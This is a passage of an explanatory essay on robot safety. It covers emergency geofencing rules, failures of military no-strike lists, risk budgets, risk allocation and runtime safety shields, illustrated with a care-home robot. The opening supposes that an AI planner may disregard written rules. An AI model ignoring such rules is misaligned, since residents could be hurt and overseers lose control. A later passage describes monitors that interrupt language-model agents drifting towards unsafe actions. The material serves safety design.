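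Replacing a block with a warning would be a worse idea on a robot run by an AI planner, because the planner may not follow written rules. The motor gate should therefore enforce the boundary, which only a person should be able to lift.

California lets emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area. Under Assembly Bill 1777 (California Legislature, 2024), an official can send a manufacturer a geofencing message, for example to clear the streets around a fire. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This duty took effect on 1 July 2026. *California AB 1777* (Khorrami Martinez, 2026) lists it alongside related duties, such as answering emergency responders' calls within 30 seconds and fitting cars with two-way voice links.

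Two minutes is a short deadline for a company, but a car at 40 km/h covers 1.3 km in that time, so one a few streets away may enter the zone before it receives the instruction. The deadline applies to the manufacturer's instruction, not to the car's exit, and a car in heavy traffic may need longer to get out. Emergency crews therefore still need the voice link to deal with a car already in their way.

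The manufacturer may not ignore the message. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* quotes the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) as warning that violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the official sets how long the zone lasts and may extend it. An expiry time removes old emergency zones from the map, but it would be dangerous for a permanent hazard such as a staircase.

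A care home could use parts of this arrangement. Any nurse could immediately close a room to the robot, for example during an outbreak of stomach flu. The closure would end after a day unless someone renewed it. Only a named manager could remove permanent zones. As with the force and speed limits, the planner could read the list of forbidden areas but not change it.

### When the list itself fails

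Armed forces keep no-strike lists of hospitals, embassies and other sites they must not attack. People apply these lists more often than robots do, but the check is similar. It compares the coordinates of a proposed target with those of the protected sites. Official inquiries into two mistaken attacks describe in detail how this check can fail. The US government carried out both attacks and ran the inquiries, so it had an interest in presenting the attacks as accidents, but it admitted serious faults in both cases.

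On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) says the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency about 300 m away. Planners had the agency's street address but needed coordinates. An intelligence officer estimated them with a land-navigation method that gives only approximate positions. None of the three maps the officer used showed the agency's building, and the estimated coordinates were those of the embassy.

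Staff then searched several databases for protected sites near those coordinates. The databases still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles (more than 6 km) away, so the search found nothing sensitive nearby. A buffer wide enough to cover that distance would have been impractical. Reviewers also compared the coordinates on the target sheet with a database entry, but an analyst had made that entry from the same mistaken estimate, so the two agreed.

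US officials had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its correct address, but nobody had entered the address in the databases. Three days before the attack, an intelligence officer who had happened to hear of the target telephoned the military task force in Naples to say that the supply agency was a block away from the marked building. He did not know that the building was an embassy. When he raised the problem again on 7 May, the aircraft was already on its way.

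According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*, the main map in use dated from 1997 and showed the embassy at its old site. The CIA's director considered the map less important than the databases, since city maps go out of date almost at once. He said the databases catalogued targets, so embassies received little attention. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Deputy Secretary of Defense Hamre (1999) called the no-strike system sound in concept but inadequate because nobody kept its data current enough. He added that this was the only one of some 900 targets in the campaign that staff had misidentified during preparation.

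Old data also seem to have contributed to a much deadlier attack on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, when US forces struck an elementary school in Minab. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Citing Bloomberg, it says Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. In March, Reuters' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* had already reported the use of old intelligence, citing two unnamed sources.

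Amnesty International's *Those responsible for deadly and unlawful US strike on school* counts 168 dead and says the school building was once part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. A site that changes use can easily be missing from a list of protected places. The Pentagon had not released its report as of October 2026, so it is uncertain whether the school was missing from such a list, and there is no official account of what the AI did.

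A US AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015, even though the hospital was correctly entered on the US military's no-strike list. The military had added it a year earlier, and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, sent the coordinates again four days before the attack. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) found that at least 35 people received them by email. The inquiry counted 30 dead. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* reports that MSF later put the number at 42.

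The aircraft took off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire, so the crew left without the no-strike data. A headquarters emailed the hospital's location to the aircraft before it took off, but the crew did not receive the message in time, and a fault then cut off the aircraft's email and video in flight. In *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*, Campbell (2015), the US commander in Afghanistan, reports that the crew then believed a missile was targeting them and moved about eight miles away, where their sensors were less accurate. Troops on the ground sent the correct coordinates of a compound they believed insurgents were using, but at that distance the aircraft's system placed the coordinates in an empty field.

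The crew looked for the nearest large building and found the hospital, which roughly matched the description they had. When the aircraft came closer, its system pointed to the correct compound, some 400 m from the hospital, but the crew kept to their first choice. One minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters as the target. The headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates were on it. The aircraft fired for about half an hour. MSF began calling for help after some 11 minutes, but the calls did not stop the attack in time.

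The planning rules did not require anyone to consult the no-strike list. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan found that the list was available for the operation but planners had not considered it, and commanders changed the rules within weeks. Other protections also failed, including the rules of engagement. The crew had watched the hospital for 68 minutes without seeing a hostile act, so the attack would have broken those rules even if the building had not been a hospital.

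An automatic check could have prevented the attack on the hospital, but only if it had compared the list with the coordinates of the building the crew was aiming at. Checking the coordinates that the troops sent would have found nothing wrong, because those belonged to the intended compound. Headquarters received the coordinates of the crew's target a minute before the first shot, which is ample time for a computer to search a list.

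| Fault in the list | Example | Would an automatic comparison of coordinates have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry | The databases placed the Belgrade embassy about four miles from its real site | No |
| Missing entry | A care home turns a storeroom into a bedroom and nobody adds it | No |
| Correct entry that never reached the crew | The Kunduz crew flew without the no-strike data | Yes, if it used the building at which the crew was aiming |

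To correct wrong entries and add missing ones, people have to report changes. After the Belgrade embassy bombing, US agencies agreed to report whenever a foreign embassy moved, and the CIA said that in future wars the government would ask other countries where their sites were. In a care home, whoever moves Mrs Lee to room 9 could update the robot's list as part of the move.

Software can do more about denylist entries that fail to reach the robot. The care-home robot can store the list on board, so that a network failure doesn't erase its forbidden zones, and refuse to start a shift if the copy is out of date. It also has to check its current position, not just the destination in its plan. "Go to the linen room" is a permitted plan, but a robot that has lost track of its position may drive into the medicine room next door instead.

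A second check on the same position estimate won't catch that mistake, for the same reason the circular check failed in Belgrade. If the estimate is 2 m off, the geofence will place the robot in the corridor while it is entering the medicine room. A magnetic strip across the threshold, which the base can detect directly, would stop the robot whatever the map shows.

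## How risk is added up over many actions

Suppose each of the care-home robot's 1,000 arm movements in a shift carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of harmful contact with a person. The probability that one movement causes no harmful contact is 0.9999, so the probability that all 1,000 cause none is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.905. The chance of at least one harmful contact is therefore about 9.5%, which is 95 times the shift's budget of 1 in 1,000. With three shifts a day, a harmful contact would occur every three or four days on average.

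For n movements that each carry a chance p, the general formula is

chance of at least one contact = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula assumes that movements are independent, so a harmful contact during one doesn't change the chance of a harmful contact during the next. A lasting fault breaks this assumption. Suppose the robot is perfectly safe in 99 shifts out of 100, but in the remaining shift its camera is misaligned and every movement has a 1 in 100 chance of harmful contact. Averaged over all shifts, the chance per movement is still 1 in 10,000, and the expected number of harmful contacts in 100 shifts is still 10. But the chance that any given shift has a harmful contact falls from 9.5% to 1%, and the shift with the fault has an average of 10.

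Correlation also affects what staff should do after a contact. If movements are independent, one contact doesn't make another more likely. With the misaligned camera, the next movement is a hundred times as dangerous as the average, and stopping the robot after the first contact would prevent about nine of the ten contacts. Engineers who tested this robot only in ordinary shifts would not detect the risk.

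### Three kinds of budget

A designer can cap the average harm per shift, the chance of any violation during a shift, or the average harm in the worst shifts.

Research on training robots mostly uses the average, in a framework called the constrained Markov decision process. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, write it as

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c] ≤ d

Here r is the reward for progress on the task at step t, c is the safety cost of that step, d is the budget, and E means the average over many runs. The discount γ, usually just below 1, makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99 per movement, a harmful contact on the 500th movement would count less than 1% as much as one at the start, so γ should be 1 if the budget is meant to cover a whole shift.

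A cap on the average per shift does not control how the total is spread over shifts. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, object that such a cap cannot guarantee a limit on the probability of a violation. A cap on the average number of harmful contacts is an exception, because that average is never smaller than the chance of at least one contact. A cap of 0.001 contacts per shift therefore also caps that chance at 1 in 1,000. A cap on the average of something else, such as seconds spent too close to a person, gives no such guarantee.

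A joint chance constraint limits the probability directly:

P(a violation at any point in the mission) ≤ Δ

The care home's budget is of this kind, with Δ equal to 1 in 1,000. It counts a bruise the same as a broken hip, and one contact in a shift the same as ten. A budget of this kind limits the risk over the whole mission. Theurkauf, Kottinger and colleagues (2023), in *Chance-Constrained Multi-Robot Motion Planning under Gaussian Uncertainties*, plan routes for up to 30 robots and instead limit the probability of collision at each time step. If that limit were 0.1% and a plan had 1,000 independent steps, the chance of a collision somewhere in the plan could be as high as 63%.

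Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average harm in the worst cases. At the 5% level, it is the average harm in the worst 5 shifts of every 100. Ekenberg, Renganathan and Olofsson (2022), in *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation*, mention it as one way to plan when errors do not follow a normal distribution. The measure requires a severity scale and enough data on bad shifts, which are rare if the robot works well.

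The three budgets can give different results for the same robots. Suppose a light touch counts as 1 unit and knocking somebody over counts as 50. Robot A brushes against someone's sleeve once every shift. Robot B knocks a resident over in 2 shifts out of 100 and touches nobody in the other 98.

| Budget | Limit | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per shift | 1 | 1 (passes) | 1 (passes) |
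| Chance of any contact in a shift | 5% | 100% (fails) | 2% (passes) |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of shifts | 5 | 1 (passes) | 20 (fails) |

Of robot B's worst five shifts in 100, two score 50 units each and three score zero, which gives the average of 20. Most residents would prefer robot A, but it fails the limit on the chance of contact, while robot B passes. Only the limit on the worst shifts rules out robot B, which knocks people over.

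### Dividing a shift's risk among its movements

A planner that has to keep a whole shift within a 1 in 1,000 chance of harmful contact needs to know how much risk each movement may take. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, call this problem risk allocation. Their method relies on the sum bound, also known as Boole's inequality:

P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

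The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So if the allowances for all the movements in a shift add up to 1 in 1,000, the risk for the whole shift is no higher than that, whether or not the movements are independent.

Ono and Williams explain why splitting the risk equally, here 1 in a million per movement, is wasteful. Their example is a racing driver who may accept a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. A good driver passes close to the wall at a corner, where this shortens the route, and keeps well away on the straight, where driving closer would save nothing.

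In the care home, the robot needs most of its risk budget for handing things to people. Suppose a shift has a total budget of 1 in 1,000, with 10 hand-overs and 990 routine movements, such as lifting a cup from an empty counter. If each routine movement is allowed a risk of 1 in 10 million, together they use about 1 in 10,000. That leaves about 9 in 100,000 for each hand-over, 90 times its share under an equal split.

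The planner then converts each allowance into a distance to keep from the person. If the error in the hand's position is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the distances are as follows.

| Movement | Allowed chance of contact | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Any movement, equal split | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.8 cm |
| Routine movement, unequal split | 1 in 10,000,000 | 5.2 cm |
| Hand-over, unequal split | 9 in 100,000 | 3.7 cm |

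Each routine movement needs less than half a centimetre more room, while each hand-over gains a full centimetre.

Ono and Williams's algorithm, Iterative Risk Allocation, finds such a split automatically. Ayton and Levine (2016), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, an MIT course note, explain it in plain language. Applied to the care home, it works like this:

1. Divide the budget equally among the movements.
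2. Plan the quickest shift that respects the resulting margins.
3. Find the movements that run right along the edge of their margin. These use their whole allowance, and a larger one might make them quicker.
4. Take back part of what the other movements are not using, and share it equally among the movements found in step 3.
5. Plan again, and repeat until the plan hardly improves.

The rule for step 4 is

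new allowance = α × old allowance + (1 − α) × risk actually taken

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.3, suppose the routine movements carry an actual risk of 1 in 100 million each, and all ten hand-overs run along the edge of their margins. After one round, each routine movement's allowance falls from 1 in a million to about 3 in 10 million, and each hand-over's rises to about 7 in 100,000. After two rounds, the figures are about 1 in 10 million and 9 in 100,000, which is the split described above.

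No round can make the plan worse, because the algorithm only takes back allowance that a movement is not using. The final allocation may still not be the best one. Ono and colleagues show that a standard optimisation method can find the best allocation for simpler problems, with no obstacles and a fixed timetable.

Ono and Williams tested the algorithm on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay as close as possible to the floor of Monterey Bay, with at most a 5% chance of hitting the seabed during the mission. They then ran each plan 100,000 times with random disturbances.

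| Method | Missions that hit the seabed | Average planned height above seabed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method with a very cautious bound | under 0.001% | 99.3 m | 1.9 s |
| Iterative Risk Allocation | 3.7% | 55.2 m | 4.1 s |
| Planning from 20 random samples | 8.5% | 51.1 m | 481.2 s |

The older method was safe but kept the vehicle too high for a good survey. The sampling method exceeded the limit and took almost 500 seconds to plan a 100-second mission.

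Iterative Risk Allocation also used less risk than it was allowed, 3.7% against 5%. One reason is that the sum bound counts overlapping failures more than once. A vehicle that is too deep at one step will often still be too deep at the next, and the sum includes both failures even though the mission fails only once. Ono and colleagues show that when all N steps always fail together, the true risk is only 1/N of the bound. If failures never coincide, the bound is exact. They consider most practical problems closer to this second case, because hitting one obstacle seldom means hitting another. For independent steps, a bound of 1% corresponds to a true risk of just over 0.99%. For the care-home robot, the excess caution would matter only if a common cause, such as the misaligned camera, accounted for much of the risk. In the camera example, the sum is 10% per shift and the true risk is 1%.

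Robot arms are harder to plan for than underwater vehicles because they have more joints and work in awkward surroundings. In *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots*, Dai, Schaffert and colleagues (2018) mention robots that support elderly people as one reason to adapt risk allocation to arms. Iterative Risk Allocation improves a plan that already keeps every step within its allowance, but finding such a plan is often the difficult part for an arm in a cluttered space. Their planner, p-Chekov, therefore gives unused risk to the points on the path that exceed their allowance and pushes the path away from obstacles at those points. They tested it on a simulated Baxter robot with a limit of 10% per plan, which is 100,000 times the care-home robot's average allowance per movement. They left out tasks whose start or end position alone was far too risky, since planning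 a better path between them is unlikely to help. This exclusion matters for hand-overs, where the danger is at the end position, next to a person's hand.

Ekenberg and colleagues work in the opposite order. They calculate the lowest risk at which each step of a proposed path can be done, then check the total against the budget. Suppose the minimum risk is 5 in 100,000 for each of the 10 hand-overs and 1 in 100 million for each routine movement. The total is about half the budget, so their check would accept the shift. An equal split would reject it, because the minimum risk of a single hand-over is 50 times its share.

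### What to charge to the budget

So far, each movement has used up budget equal to its estimated chance of harmful contact. This is close to what matters to the home, but it ignores severity. Multiplying the chance by a severity score would make a possible bruise use less of the budget than an equally likely fracture, though somebody would then have to decide how many bruises equal a fracture. Harmful contacts should also be so rare that staff can rarely check the estimates against what happened. Near misses are more frequent and can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

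Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, describe a benchmark that charges for near misses. It has 66 simulated tabletop scenarios with hazards such as hot cookware, fragile objects and table edges. For each hazard, the software keeps a score q that, as in SafeVLA-Bench, turns negative when the robot breaks a limit. Between zero and a threshold ε, the robot is in a warning zone, where costs already build up:

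cumulative cost = Σ over time Σ over hazards w × g(max(0, ε − q))

The weight w sets the importance of each hazard, and the function g penalizes deeper intrusions more heavily. The benchmark also records exposure time, the number of time steps in which at least one score is below its threshold.

Accumulated risk and exposure time can differ. Suppose the 5 cm limit around Mrs Lee's oxygen dial has a warning zone extending another 5 cm. On the first delivery, the hand passes at 6 cm for one second, 4 cm inside the zone. On the second, it hovers at 9 cm for four seconds, 1 cm inside the zone. If risk is depth multiplied by time, both deliveries add 4 units, though the exposure is four times as long on the second. If risk grows with the square of the depth, the first delivery adds 16 units and the second still adds 4. The choice of g therefore determines whether a brief close pass or a long distant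 one uses less of the robot's budget.

Lyu and colleagues report complete results for four models. Two of them, Diffusion Policy and ACT, learn movements from demonstrations without a large language model.

| Model | Succeeded safely | Succeeded with a violation | Failed safely | Failed with a violation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 0.18 |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 0.29 |
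| Diffusion Policy | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 0.34 |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 0.39 |

Violations occurred in 12.5% of OpenVLA-oft's successful runs and 37.5% of ACT's, which a simple success rate would not show. The weaker models were not more cautious, since a larger share of their failures involved violations. Hot objects produced the highest costs for both the best and the worst model. When the researchers degraded the camera images, costs rose clearly before the rate of safe success collapsed, which supports using near misses as an early warning.

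In one run that Lyu and colleagues analysed in detail, the robot lifted a pot but spent 62% of the time in at least one warning or violation zone. It was too close to a heat source for about 40% of the run but never broke the heat limit. A count of violations would have recorded only a brief crossing of a spatial boundary. This happened in simulation, without people, so the results do not show how often such exposure leads to injury.

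A home that budgets near misses needs to know how many occur for each harmful contact. If it had recorded one harmful contact for every 1,000 near misses, a risk budget of 1 in 1,000 per shift would allow one near miss per shift. If the true ratio were one in 200, that near miss would carry five times the intended risk.

The weights are also a matter of judgement. Tayal and Nambi use a vision-language model to score each camera image from 0 to 1 on five questions, then add up the weighted scores. In two of their test environments, the weights are 5 for how close the nearest obstacle is, 5 for touching it, 4 for moving towards it, 3 for lack of room to manoeuvre and 2 for how hidden it is. A robot that is about to hit a half-hidden obstacle in a tight space can score up to 14 without touching anything. A robot that touches an obstacle in plain view while moving away from it, with plenty of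 room, scores about 10. This may be sensible for teaching a robot to avoid danger early, but it would be odd in a budget for harm.

The researchers then adjust the scores using one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened. Every image from an unsafe run is labeled unsafe, even those taken before anything went wrong. The adjusted scores can rank images by danger, but they are not probabilities of injury.

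### Training a robot to keep its average cost low

SafeVLA, a training method for VLAs, uses a budget during training. The robot practises a task by reinforcement learning, with a limit on its average safety cost. Tayal and Nambi describe the usual technique, in which the training software maximises

reward − λ × safety cost

The number λ sets how heavily danger counts against the robot as it learns. The software raises λ when the average danger score of recent runs is above the limit, which teaches the robot to be more careful, and lowers λ when the average is below the limit.

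According to Tayal and Nambi, the penalty for risk tends to fluctuate during training and can make the robot cautious even where there is no danger. The method also limits only the average, so individual runs can still include serious violations. Hu and colleagues add that it has no explicit mechanism for enforcing a limit once the robot is at work. A VLA trained this way may take fewer risks on a typical delivery, but the care home would still need separate software to keep a running total of risk over the shift.

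ShieldVLA, Tayal and Nambi's own method, switches between two training goals instead of applying a penalty. A second network estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. If it can, the robot learns only from the task's reward, and otherwise it learns only how to get back to safety. The researchers report that, averaged over five test environments, ShieldVLA's cumulative cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. They don't claim to guarantee safety, because the second network learns from limited data and imperfect scores. The finished robot also runs without a safety filter, so any error in training directly affects its movements.

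Another drawback of training by trial and error is that the robot has to make mistakes to learn how harmful they are. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead trains a VLA with safety costs that a video model predicts for its future actions. The accuracy of the total therefore depends on how accurate those predictions are.

### Where the total misleads

A running total can look precise even if the estimates behind it are wrong. If every movement is ten times as risky as estimated, the counter shows 1 in 1,000 at the end of the shift when the true figure is about 1 in 100. To check an allowance of 9 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, the home would need about 33,000 consecutive hand-overs without a harmful contact. At 10 per shift and three shifts a day, this would take one robot three years.

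Engineers usually have to rely on a model of the robot's errors instead, and the model matters enormously for such small probabilities. Ekenberg and colleagues warn that assuming a normal distribution can lead to serious miscalculation. They give a formula for the margin that is sufficient whatever the shape of the distribution, provided its mean and standard deviation are known:

margin = √((1 − δ)/δ) × standard deviation

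Here δ is the allowed chance of contact. With a standard deviation of 1 cm, the margin for a hand-over grows from 3.7 cm to just over a metre when δ is 9 in 100,000, and from 4.8 cm to 10 m when δ is 1 in a million. No robot can hand over a cup from a metre away, so the designer has to find out how often large errors occur, and a few thousand ordinary measurements are too few to show this.

Risk allocation assigns 90% of the budget to hand-overs, so their risk estimates are especially important. If hand-overs are three times as risky as estimated, the shift's risk is 2.8 times the budget, compared with about 1.2 times if the same error affects only the routine movements. Hand-over risk is also the hardest to estimate, because it depends on what another person does.

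All three kinds of budget can permit rare but severe harms. Suppose robot C kills a resident in 1 shift in 10,000 and otherwise never touches anyone, and the designer has scored a death at 1,000 units of harm. Its average harm is 0.1 units per shift, its chance of contact is 0.01%, and the average harm in its worst 5% of shifts is 2 units. It therefore passes every limit applied to robots A and B, although a home with three shifts a day would expect a death about every nine years. Scoring a death at 10,000 units would raise the average for the worst 5% of shifts to 20 units and rule the robot out, so whether it passes depends on the score the designer chooses for a death.

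A separate budget for severe harm avoids this exchange rate. Ono and colleagues' planner can apply several limits at once. In their small passenger aircraft example, the chance of missing one of the flight's goals must be below 1%, and the chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone must be at most 0.0001%. The care home could likewise keep its budget of 1 in 1,000 for any harmful contact and add a far smaller budget for contacts that could break a bone.

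Adding up harms to different people also raises a question of fairness. If the robot makes ten hand-overs per shift at the full allowance, all to Mrs Lee, she can expect a harmful contact about once a year. If it divides them equally among ten residents, each can expect one about every ten years. A budget for the whole shift permits both because the total risk is the same.

Risk allocation could even make the unequal outcome more likely. The algorithm gives more risk to movements where extra care would add the most time. If Mrs Lee's hands shake and a careful hand-over to her is slow, the quickest plan may involve more risk for her than for a resident with a steady grip, even though she is more easily hurt. A cap for each person would prevent this, and rules for rocket launches already combine such a cap with a limit on the total. With a cap of 2 in 10,000 per person per shift, Mrs Lee could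 receive two hand-overs at the full allowance. After that, the robot would have to be more careful with her or set the cup on her table. The cap should also cover people who get nothing from the delivery, such as a visitor in the next chair.

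## How a remaining budget limits the next action

Risk allocation divides a budget before the shift starts, but few shifts go entirely to plan. Someone might ask for a second cup of water, or a visitor might stand in the robot's planned path. The robot therefore needs an up-to-date total of the remaining budget each time the planner proposes a movement.

A gate that keeps a running total works in four steps:

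1. Estimate the safety cost of the proposed action.
2. Compare it with a limit that depends on the remaining budget.
3. Let the robot carry out the action if the cost is within the limit, and substitute a fallback if it isn't.
4. Subtract the cost of whatever the robot did, including the fallback.

Suppose that by mid-afternoon the care-home robot has used 6 in 10,000 of its risk budget of 1 in 1,000, which leaves 4 in 10,000. The planner then proposes a hand-over with a risk of 0.9 in 10,000. If the gate only checks whether the action fits within the remaining budget, it allows the hand-over, and 3.1 in 10,000 remains.

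The gate has to deduct this risk from the budget even if the hand-over goes well. If it added the risk back after every harmless movement, each movement could use the whole budget, and the total risk for the shift would have no effective limit. If nothing is added back, the sum bound keeps the chance of harm over the whole shift at or below 1 in 1,000, provided the estimates are right. This holds even if the planner chooses each movement in response to the one before.

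When a budget limits something measurable, such as seconds spent too close to a person, the gate can subtract the measured amount after each movement. However, a movement may use more of the budget than expected. If 2 seconds are left and a movement that should have used 1.5 uses 4, the robot overruns its budget by 2 seconds.

### Dividing what is left by the steps that remain

If the gate allows any action that fits into the remaining budget, a single movement early in the shift can use all of it. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a stricter rule. The system, called the Constraint Projection Safety Shield, checks each action that a trained driving policy chooses for a simulated car. Its basic limit is

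limit for the next action = remaining budget / remaining steps

In the care home, this gives a limit of 1 in a million for the first of the 1,000 movements. If the first 500 movements use none of the budget, the limit doubles to 2 in a million. If they use nine tenths of it, the limit falls to 0.2 in a million.

The shield then multiplies the limit by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor gets smaller when traffic is dense and when its density has just changed sharply from the recent average. A care-home version might use a factor of 0.5 in a busy dining room, which would halve the risk the robot could take there. If an action's risk exceeds the limit, the shield replaces it with the available action that has the lowest predicted risk from nearby vehicles. The driving policy needs no retraining.

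The formula suits driving, where one step is much like the next, but here it would bring back the equal split that risk allocation avoids. The robot could not give Mrs Lee her morning water until near the end of the shift, because a hand-over with a risk of 9 in 100,000 would exceed the limit until only 11 movements were left. Even then, the hand-over would be allowed only if the robot had used almost none of its budget.

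A designer can avoid this by reserving the planned allowances. The limit for the next movement is then the remaining budget minus whatever the plan has set aside for later movements, so a planned hand-over can take place at any time. Unused allowances can cover unplanned requests. If the 990 routine movements each have an allowance of 1 in 10 million but use only 1 in 100 million, they leave about 9 in 100,000 unused over the shift, which is enough for one extra hand-over, though only towards the end.

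### The driving tests

Tomashevskiy tested the shield on four simulated driving tasks, each at four levels of traffic variation. The collision rates below are averages over those levels.

| Task | Without the shield | With the shield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.1119 | 0.0120 | 89.3% |
| Highway | 0.0855 | 0.0051 | 94.1% |
| Intersection | 0.0450 | 0.0073 | 83.8% |
| Racetrack | 0.0863 | 0.0032 | 96.3% |
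| Average | 0.0822 | 0.0069 | 91.6% |

The same driving policy controlled the car in both columns, so the shield accounts for the difference, but the budget's share of that effect is unclear. Tomashevskiy argues that a fixed limit would be too loose in dense traffic and too strict in light traffic, but did not test one. Any filter that replaced risky actions with the least risky alternative might have achieved much of the same reduction.

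The benefit was also uneven. When merging traffic varied most, the collision rate fell only from 0.0254 to 0.0198. Chance could explain this drop, because the standard deviation of the unshielded rate was far larger, at 0.083. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the tests used a limited number of random seeds and short training runs.

Cars with the shield had a smaller minimum distance to other vehicles or the edge of the track in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and traffic. In the most variable traffic, it was 17% to 36% smaller. Tomashevskiy takes this as a sign that the shield intervenes selectively instead of imposing wide gaps everywhere. That would fit the lower collision rates, but a smaller gap leaves less room for error if a sensor misjudges a distance. The distance figures also need checking, because the main text gives the same numbers for average variation that the appendix gives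 for high variation, and one value in the appendix drops implausibly from 12.31 to 0.124.

The paper doesn't report how often the shield intervened or how well the cars still did their tasks. It offers a theoretical bound instead:

loss of reward ≤ η × Δ / (1 − γ)

Here η is the highest chance of an intervention at any step, Δ is the most reward one intervention can remove, and γ is the discount on later rewards. With η = 5%, Δ = 1 point and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 5 points, compared with 100 points for a policy that earns 1 point at every step. The proof includes no loss from steps without an intervention. But a car that brakes once is in a different place afterwards, so one intervention can affect many later steps.

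The shield's safety guarantee holds only if a fallback within the limit always exists. Suppose Mrs Lee takes hold of the cup while the gripper is still closed around it, and the limit is then 2 in 10 million. Holding on, letting go and pulling back might each carry a risk of about 1 in 100,000, so all three exceed the limit. The gate should then choose the least dangerous one and subtract its full risk from the budget, even if the budget falls below zero.

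### Free steps followed by an expensive one

The limit rises whenever the robot uses less than its share of the budget. With a budget of 1 and 100 steps, the limit changes as follows if no step so far has used any of the budget.

| Steps taken | Steps left | Highest cost allowed for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.02 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 1 | 1.00 |

The last step may cost 100 times as much as the first. The total still stays within the budget, because no limit is ever larger than the amount left. Tomashevskiy's own proof doesn't cover this case, since it requires the limits for all the steps to add up to no more than the budget. Here they add up to

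1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 5.19

which is more than five times the budget.

In the care home, a quiet shift would let the robot take a chance of 1 in 1,000 on its final movement, a thousand times what it could risk on the first. The shift would meet its budget, but whoever was next to the robot at that moment would bear all of the risk. The gate therefore needs a separate cap for each action:

limit = the smaller of (remaining budget / remaining steps) and the cap

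A cap of 9 in 100,000 would prevent even the last movement of an uneventful shift from carrying more risk than a planned hand-over. The cap would also apply if the gate used reserved allowances instead of dividing the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, combine two such checks for software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other programs. One threshold blocks any single action that looks immediately hazardous. Another interrupts the agent when the combined evidence of current and accumulated risk is high enough. But their accumulated evidence fades:

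new score = β × old score + (1 − β) × risk of this step

With β = 0.9, a step that scores 0.8 adds 0.08, and after 20 harmless steps only about 0.01 remains. The system also averages the most recent steps. Letting scores fade is reasonable for a monitor meant to detect an agent drifting towards unsafe behaviour, because old evidence becomes less relevant. A shift budget shouldn't fade, because a risk taken at 8 a.m. counts as much towards the shift's total as one taken at 3 p.m.

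### Showing the planner what is left

The driving policy doesn't receive the remaining budget from Tomashevskiy's shield. A care-home planner without this information might repeatedly propose hand-overs that the gate blocks. If it received the remaining budget, it could hand Mrs Lee her cup when most of the budget was left and set the cup on her table when little was left. It could also choose when to save or use the budget.

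Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, train policies with this information. They add the remaining budget, z, to the description of the situation that the policy receives at each step. After a step with safety cost l, the new value is

z_new = (z − l) / γ

where γ discounts later safety costs. As long as z is at least zero, the policy is trained on the ordinary cost of the task. Once z falls below zero, every step incurs a large fixed penalty instead. In one task, balancing a double pendulum, an ordinary step cost between 0 and 1, and a step after the budget had run out cost 200.

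Discounting also makes an unused budget grow. With γ = 0.99, dividing by γ increases it by about 1% per step, so a budget of 1 becomes 2.7 after 100 steps that use none of it. The robot could take more risk later in the shift than the home intended. In all their experiments with Sauté RL, Sootla and colleagues set γ to 1, which keeps the budget from growing.

Sauté RL is designed to keep every run within its budget, not just the average run. All its test runs on the pendulum tasks stayed within budget, while some runs went over with methods that limit only the average. In Safety Gym, a harder navigation benchmark, a few Sauté RL runs also exceeded the budget. The mathematical guarantee requires an infinite penalty for going over, but training has to use a finite one. Raising the penalty to 10,000 or more led to additional violations, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems.

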